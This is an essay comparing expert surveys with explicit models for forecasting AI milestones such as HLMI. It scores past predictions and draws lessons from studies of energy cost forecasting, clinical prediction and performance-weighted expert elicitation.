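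Four misses out of five is a poor record, but the site picks what it calls the loudest predictions, and bold claims with short deadlines attract the most attention. The site also has to decide what each claim meant. Observer reports that by January 2026 the head of Anthropic's coding product was saying that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Amodei was therefore a little early if he meant code at companies like his own, but badly wrong if he meant all code.

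Todd is kinder to the company leaders and suggests that when they say something will happen in six months, it will probably take six to eighteen. Another of Amodei's forecasts can test this correction. In January 2026 he said that AI was six to twelve months from handling most software engineering from start to finish. His own deadline is therefore January 2027, and Todd's correction would extend it to the middle of that year or later.

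Forecasts about the wider economy have held up well. Todd predicted in 2025 that most of the economy would carry on much as before for a while, and most other forecasters agreed. By October 2026, AI had not had a large effect on output or employment. The panel slightly underestimated how much people would use AI at work. Most members expected it to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%.

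In 2025 and 2026, forecasters usually underestimated how quickly AI capabilities and AI companies' revenues would grow, but they were about right on how little the rest of the economy would change. No single correction factor would have fixed all their forecasts, because moving every date earlier would have improved those about mathematics but worsened those about employment.

### Why surveys and models are hard to compare

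This record doesn't show that models are more accurate than surveys, because the two forecast different things. Surveys missed the mathematics by decades, while AI 2027 was only somewhat too fast, but ESPAI's respondents gave dates for dozens of specific tasks, which left them many chances to be wrong. Most explicit models produce a date for one distant milestone, and only their inputs can be checked sooner. No model in wide use gave a date for solving a Millennium Prize problem, so none could be wrong about it. AI 2027 did make near-term predictions, but they were based on judgement as well as on extending trends, so its success can't be credited to a formula.

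The forecasts also cover different periods, one year for the AI Digest's respondents and up to fifty for ESPAI's, so these results don't show whether the AI Digest group was more skilled or just had an easier task.

Ideally, one would compare forecasters on many questions with the same deadlines. The closest Alexander comes to this is an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. Forecasters beat a simple formula based on past frequencies, including on AI questions, but their advantage there was only about 70% as large. AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects, or the questions chosen about it may have been harder.

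Levermore warns that good or bad scores on narrow tasks may not carry over to HLMI. Few forecasts of HLMI itself can be scored yet. The 2016 survey put the chance of HLMI by 2025 at 10%. It did not arrive, so the penalty is 0.1² = 0.01, while someone who had thought HLMI impossible would have received a better score of 0.

The next few years will do little to settle when to expect HLMI unless it arrives in that time. For example, one forecaster might give it an even chance of arriving by 2042 and another an even chance by 2098, both counting from the end of 2024 and each assuming a constant yearly chance. They would put the probability of HLMI by the end of 2030 at about 21% and 5%. If it has arrived by then, their squared-error penalties would be 0.63 and 0.89. If it has not, the penalties would be 0.04 and 0.003, which would leave their 56-year disagreement mostly unresolved.

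## Studies that compare judgement and models directly

Nobody has yet scored an expert survey and an explicit model on the same AI questions with the same deadlines. But Epoch AI has compared forecast dates from the two methods, and researchers in energy and medicine have compared the methods' accuracy in those fields.

### Ten forecasts side by side

In January 2023 Epoch AI reviewed five models and five judgement-based forecasts. Eight staff members weighted each forecast by how much they trusted it, and Epoch AI used the average weights to merge each group of five into one curve.

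| Forecast | Weight | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model | 50% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Davidson's priors | 28% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 |
| Past shifts in economic growth | 16% | 8% | 21% | after 2100 |
| Rate of past discoveries in AI | 3% | 8% | 15% | after 3000 |
| Whole brain emulation | 3% | 25% | 88% | 2064 |
| **Models combined** | | 27% | 54% | 2089 |
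| Samotsvety | 40% | 60% | 89% | 2043 |
| Metaculus | 23% | 63% | 83% | 2039 |
| Cotra's own view | 17% | 60% | 97% | 2040 |
| Karnofsky's own view | 12% | 44% | 67% | 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 8% | 40% | 74% | 2059 |
| **Judgement combined** | | 57% | 88% | 2045 |

(Samotsvety is a team of forecasters with strong records on other questions.)

The models' combined median is 44 years later than the judgement-based one, mostly because of the three models that use base rates. Together these have 47% of the weight, and each leaves about 80% of its probability to the years after 2100. They therefore put

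0.28 × 80% + 0.16 × 79% + 0.03 × 85% ≈ 38%

of the combined probability beyond 2100 before the other two models add anything. Cotra's model alone had a median of 2052, which is seven years later than the combined judgement and seven years earlier than the survey of researchers. So the review doesn't show that models in general gave later dates than people did. It shows that Epoch AI's staff put nearly half their trust in models with very long tails. They also disagreed with one another. With one person's weights, the models give a 33% chance by 2100, and with another's they give 69%.

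Epoch AI combined the two groups by different rules. It averaged the models' probabilities, on the reasoning that each model is right only if its assumptions hold, so that the weight can stand for the probability of those assumptions. For the judgement-based forecasts, which already take many considerations into account, it used the geometric mean of odds. This makes the two medians not strictly comparable, and Epoch AI warns that the choice of rule can matter even more than the weights. Near the medians, however, it seems to matter little. Applied to the figures in the table, both rules give the models about 51% by 2100, and both give the judgement-based forecasts about 57% by 2050. (Epoch AI's own figure of 54% for the models comes from curves that it fitted to the forecasts.)

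The rule for the models has another weakness. The weights add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for the possibility that all five models are wrong. It also treats the models as rivals, although some of them could be right together. If Cotra's model and the brain emulation model describe two real and independent routes to transformative AI, the chance that at least one succeeds by 2050 is

1 − (1 − 0.47) × (1 − 0.25) ≈ 60%,

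and no average of 47% and 25% can be that high.

The ten forecasts also concern different events. The survey asked about HLMI. Samotsvety forecast a machine that judges could not distinguish from a person in the top 5% who can consult experts. The growth model forecasts a change in the economy, whatever its cause. Epoch AI regards models as a way to form a starting probability and judgement as what a forecaster believes after considering everything else, so the two could differ without either being wrong.

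By 2026 the order had reversed, and models gave earlier dates than surveys. Sarma and colleagues put the central estimates of models based on computing power in the 2030s, while the latest survey date available to them was 2047. Descendants of Cotra's model had moved some twenty years earlier, only slightly more than the 17 years by which AI Impacts' date for HLMI had moved. Most of the reversal happened because forecasters stopped giving base-rate models much weight.

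### RAND's assessment

Sarma and colleagues' review for RAND lists the strengths and weaknesses of each method but does not test them against each other. Surveys draw on people who know the technical obstacles, and repeated surveys show how those people react to events. But AI researchers have no record of forecasting AGI, and superforecasters, who do have a forecasting record, know little about AI. The review finds no empirical basis for deciding which kind of expertise should count for more. It cites an analysis of 95 older predictions in which experts' dates looked just like non-experts'.

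Models based on computing power start from measurable quantities and stated assumptions, but some of their inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. The review found that nobody had systematically replicated the influential models.

The review also rates the robustness of several kinds of evidence. It gives high ratings to trends in computing power and investment and to the general movement towards earlier dates, and low ratings to specific dates, whether from surveys or models. These ratings describe how consistent and independent the evidence is, not how accurate it has proved.

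The researchers disclose that GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 drafted most of the review's text, while people set the direction, checked the facts and citations, and revised. They found and corrected some invented references and overstated claims, and saw no sign that the errors leaned in one direction. Still, the review recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose future they predict, and three of those organisations made the models that drafted it. Its ratings usefully summarise a scattered literature, but they are weaker evidence than a measured comparison would be.

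### Forecasts of energy costs

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared expert and model-based forecasts of energy technology costs in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They checked forecasts from various past years against actual costs in 2019 for six technologies. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists these as nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell for making hydrogen.

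On one side were expert elicitations, which are structured surveys that ask specialists for a range of possible costs. On the other were four simple models of two types. Models based on Moore's law assume that costs fall by a constant percentage each year. Models based on Wright's law assume that costs fall by a constant percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. If a technology gets 20% cheaper with each doubling and total production grows tenfold, which is about 3.3 doublings, its cost falls to

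0.8^3.3 ≈ 48%

of the starting level.

The models forecast technology costs better than the experts did. Each method gave ranges meant to contain the actual cost 90% of the time, and the models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' did. The models' medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account by CMCC, a climate research centre that took part.

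But for five of the six technologies, the median forecasts from both methods were higher than the actual cost. Meng and colleagues suggest that policy, social pressure and markets had changed the whole energy sector, so that costs fell faster than either past data or expert opinion implied. They also warn against generalising, since the test covered at most ten years and a few related technologies, and some of the expert forecast ranges did include the actual cost.

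Studies often find that experts are overconfident. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, note that in retrospective reviews, actual values too often fall outside the ranges experts gave. Experts do revise their forecasts in response to errors. After wind power became cheaper much faster than specialists had predicted in 2015, a new survey in 2020 produced forecasts of 2050 costs that were 50% lower (*Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*). AI Impacts' respondents also revised their forecasts between 2022 and 2023.

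The models that forecast better in this comparison were short formulas of a kind already tested on many other technologies. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, applied six such formulas to 62 technologies, each time using only the data available at some past date to forecast what came next. Wright's law gave the best forecasts. Larger models of the whole energy economy have done much worse. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* reports that most of them overestimated the cost of renewable energy and underestimated how fast it would spread. The energy results therefore support extrapolation methods that have passed many tests, but they give no reason to trust a complicated model just because it is explicit.

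### Clinical judgement and statistical rules

Psychologists have compared judgement with formulas for much longer. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed twenty studies in which skilled professionals and statistical rules predicted the same things, such as students' grades or parole violations. The rules consistently did better, and many clinicians reacted with hostility, as *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* recounts.

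Meehl set strict conditions for a fair comparison between a person and a rule, which Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) describe in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*. Both must have the same data, and researchers must test the rule on cases that they did not use to build it. Without the second condition, a rule could look accurate just because its builder had fitted it to the test cases.

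Later reviews also favoured statistical methods, but by a modest margin. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that they were about 10% more accurate on average in studies of health and behaviour. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covers 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

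Medical diagnosis is a partial exception. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* finds that clinical prediction rules did not consistently beat doctors at ruling out disease or at avoiding missed cases. It left out many of the studies in an earlier review that had favoured statistical tools for appendicitis, because those studies had tested the doctors and the tools on different patients or at different times.

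According to Mellers and colleagues, several psychologists have concluded from this work that people should choose which facts matter and a formula should combine them. Cotra's model divides the task in roughly this way, but she had no past cases on which to test her formula.

### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Roger Cooke's method relies on experts to make the forecast and tries to identify which of them to trust. The analyst asks experts to give ranges for the quantity of interest and for other quantities in their field whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. Each expert's weight then depends on statistical accuracy and informativeness, as Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke explain in *Are Performance Weights Beneficial?*

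Suppose two experts each give 90% ranges for 20 test quantities. About 18 of each expert's ranges should contain the true value. If only 10 of the first expert's ranges do, that expert is badly overconfident and gets almost no weight. If all 20 of the second expert's ranges do, but only because they are very wide, they are accurate but uninformative, which also lowers that expert's weight. The method favours experts whose ranges are narrow but still contain the true value about 90% of the time.

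*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) tested the method on 530 experts and 580 test quantities. The simplest approach was to combine the experts' best guesses with equal weight. Combining their whole distributions and taking the median was 46% better than this, and also weighting the distributions by performance raised the improvement to 65%.

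Most of the gain came from using people's uncertainty at all. Suppose one expert is sure that a quantity lies between 9 and 11, while another thinks it could be anywhere from 5 to 95. The average of their best guesses, 10 and 50, is 30. If each spreads their probability evenly over their range, the median of the combined distribution is about 11, because the first expert's probability is all near 10 and the second's is spread thinly over a wide range. This result supports AI Impacts' practice of averaging whole curves instead of dates. AI Impacts does not weight its respondents by performance.

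Test questions identify good forecasters better than reputation does. Cooke writes in the magazine Resources that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status. If that also holds in AI, surveying researchers who publish in leading venues will select people who know the subject but who may not be good at forecasting it.

### What carries over to AI

The cost of a solar module meant the same thing in 2009 and 2019, and researchers had long records of it. Meehl's psychologists could observe outcomes for many patients, students and prisoners, and Cooke's test quantities had known answers. HLMI, by contrast, will arrive at most once, and people may well disagree about whether it has arrived.

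Forecasting wars and political crises is more like forecasting AI milestones than clinical prediction is. Mellers and colleagues point out that nobody can observe thousands of versions of the Syrian civil war and fit a formula to them. Even the outcome can be unclear. In 2023, analysts still disagreed about whether uneasy truces in parts of Syria counted as an end to hostilities. People usually make the forecasts in this field, and Mellers and colleagues think it is hard to apply the clinical results there. Applying those results to HLMI calls for even more caution, because analysts of a civil war can study earlier civil wars, while HLMI has no earlier cases.

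The energy results apply better to a model's inputs. The price of computation, like the price of a solar module, has been measured for a long time. Panels' forecasts of training costs and of METR's time horizon both fell below the existing trends, so the evidence so far fits the energy results. A forecaster who has both a panel's opinion and a long, stable series for an input should probably start from the series. But the energy models also underestimated the pace of change when the whole sector changed, and an extrapolated AI trend would do the same if AI began to speed up its own development.

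Cooke's method would need a panel that answers repeatedly. LEAP, for example, could score its members' forecasts of benchmarks and revenue and use the scores to weight their forecasts of AGI, but it is doubtful that this would help. In the AI Digest survey, accuracy on benchmarks was only weakly related to when people expected HLMI, so weighting by accuracy would hardly have changed the combined HLMI date. Benchmark scores also tend to rise together, so a forecaster may get ten of them right because of one good guess about the general pace of progress.

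### Ways to combine people and models

The simplest way to combine judgement with a model is to average their predictions. Mellers and colleagues describe a study of catalogue sales in which the average of managers' predictions and a statistical model's was more accurate than either. The researchers suspected that the models were too rigid and the managers too flexible, so their errors partly cancelled out. In another project, forecasters could see a model's prediction when they predicted quantities such as the price of petrol in Nairobi. The project weighted the human and model predictions according to their past accuracy and how similar they were, and the combined predictions were more accurate than those of people working alone.

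For a distant AI milestone, there is no record of past accuracy from which to set the weights. An alternative is to use expert judgement and models for the parts of the problem each handles best. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method for energy technologies that are too new to have much cost data. Experts rate how complex the design is and how much engineers must adapt it to each site, rather than forecasting the cost, which they do badly. The analyst then looks up how quickly costs have fallen for older technologies with similar ratings. When researchers checked the method on solar and wind technologies, its projected ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of the actual costs.

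A version for AI might ask researchers to rate the tasks in an occupation by how quickly a worker finds out whether the work is right and how much the work depends on unwritten knowledge. Researchers would describe work and methods instead of naming a year. A modeller could then use the measured rate of progress on tasks with similar ratings. The approach would still need data on tasks with slow feedback and unwritten knowledge, which are the tasks that benchmarks cover least.

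### Forecasts that share evidence

All these combinations work best when people and models make different errors, but in AI forecasting the two often rely on the same evidence. Epoch AI's review includes Cotra's model on the model side and a personal forecast she derived from it on the judgement side. Karnofsky's forecast also draws on several of the reviewed models. Samotsvety had recently moved its forecast to earlier dates, largely because its members had shifted from base-rate models to inside-view ones. These three forecasts make up 69% of the weight on the judgement side.

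A small example shows what goes wrong if a reader ignores this. Suppose the reader starts at 50% for transformative AI by 2040. A survey, a model and a team of forecasters then each say 70%, which is odds of 7 to 3. If each has separate evidence, the reader should multiply the odds:

(7/3)³ ≈ 12.7,

which is a probability of 93%. If all three rely on the same graph, the second and third add nothing, and the answer stays at 70%. Between these extremes, let ρ be the correlation between the forecasts' errors. Under standard statistical assumptions, the three are worth

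3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent forecasts, and the reader should raise 7/3 to that power.

| Correlation | Independent forecasts they are worth | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 73% |
| 1 | 1 | 70% |

A reader who says 93% when the evidence supports only 70% can expect a Brier penalty of about 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 they would get by ignoring all three forecasts and staying at 50%.

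Mellers and colleagues encountered this problem in forecasting tournaments. When many people forecast alone, each with some information the others lacked, the researchers improved the average forecast by moving it further from 50%, for example from 70% to 90%. The adjustment was unnecessary for teams of superforecasters, who shared nearly everything they found.

Sarma and colleagues treat agreement between methods as a stronger signal, but warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. The record so far supports this warning. People and models have mostly erred in the same direction, on both energy costs and AI, so a survey and a model that give the same date should count as much less than two separate pieces of evidence.
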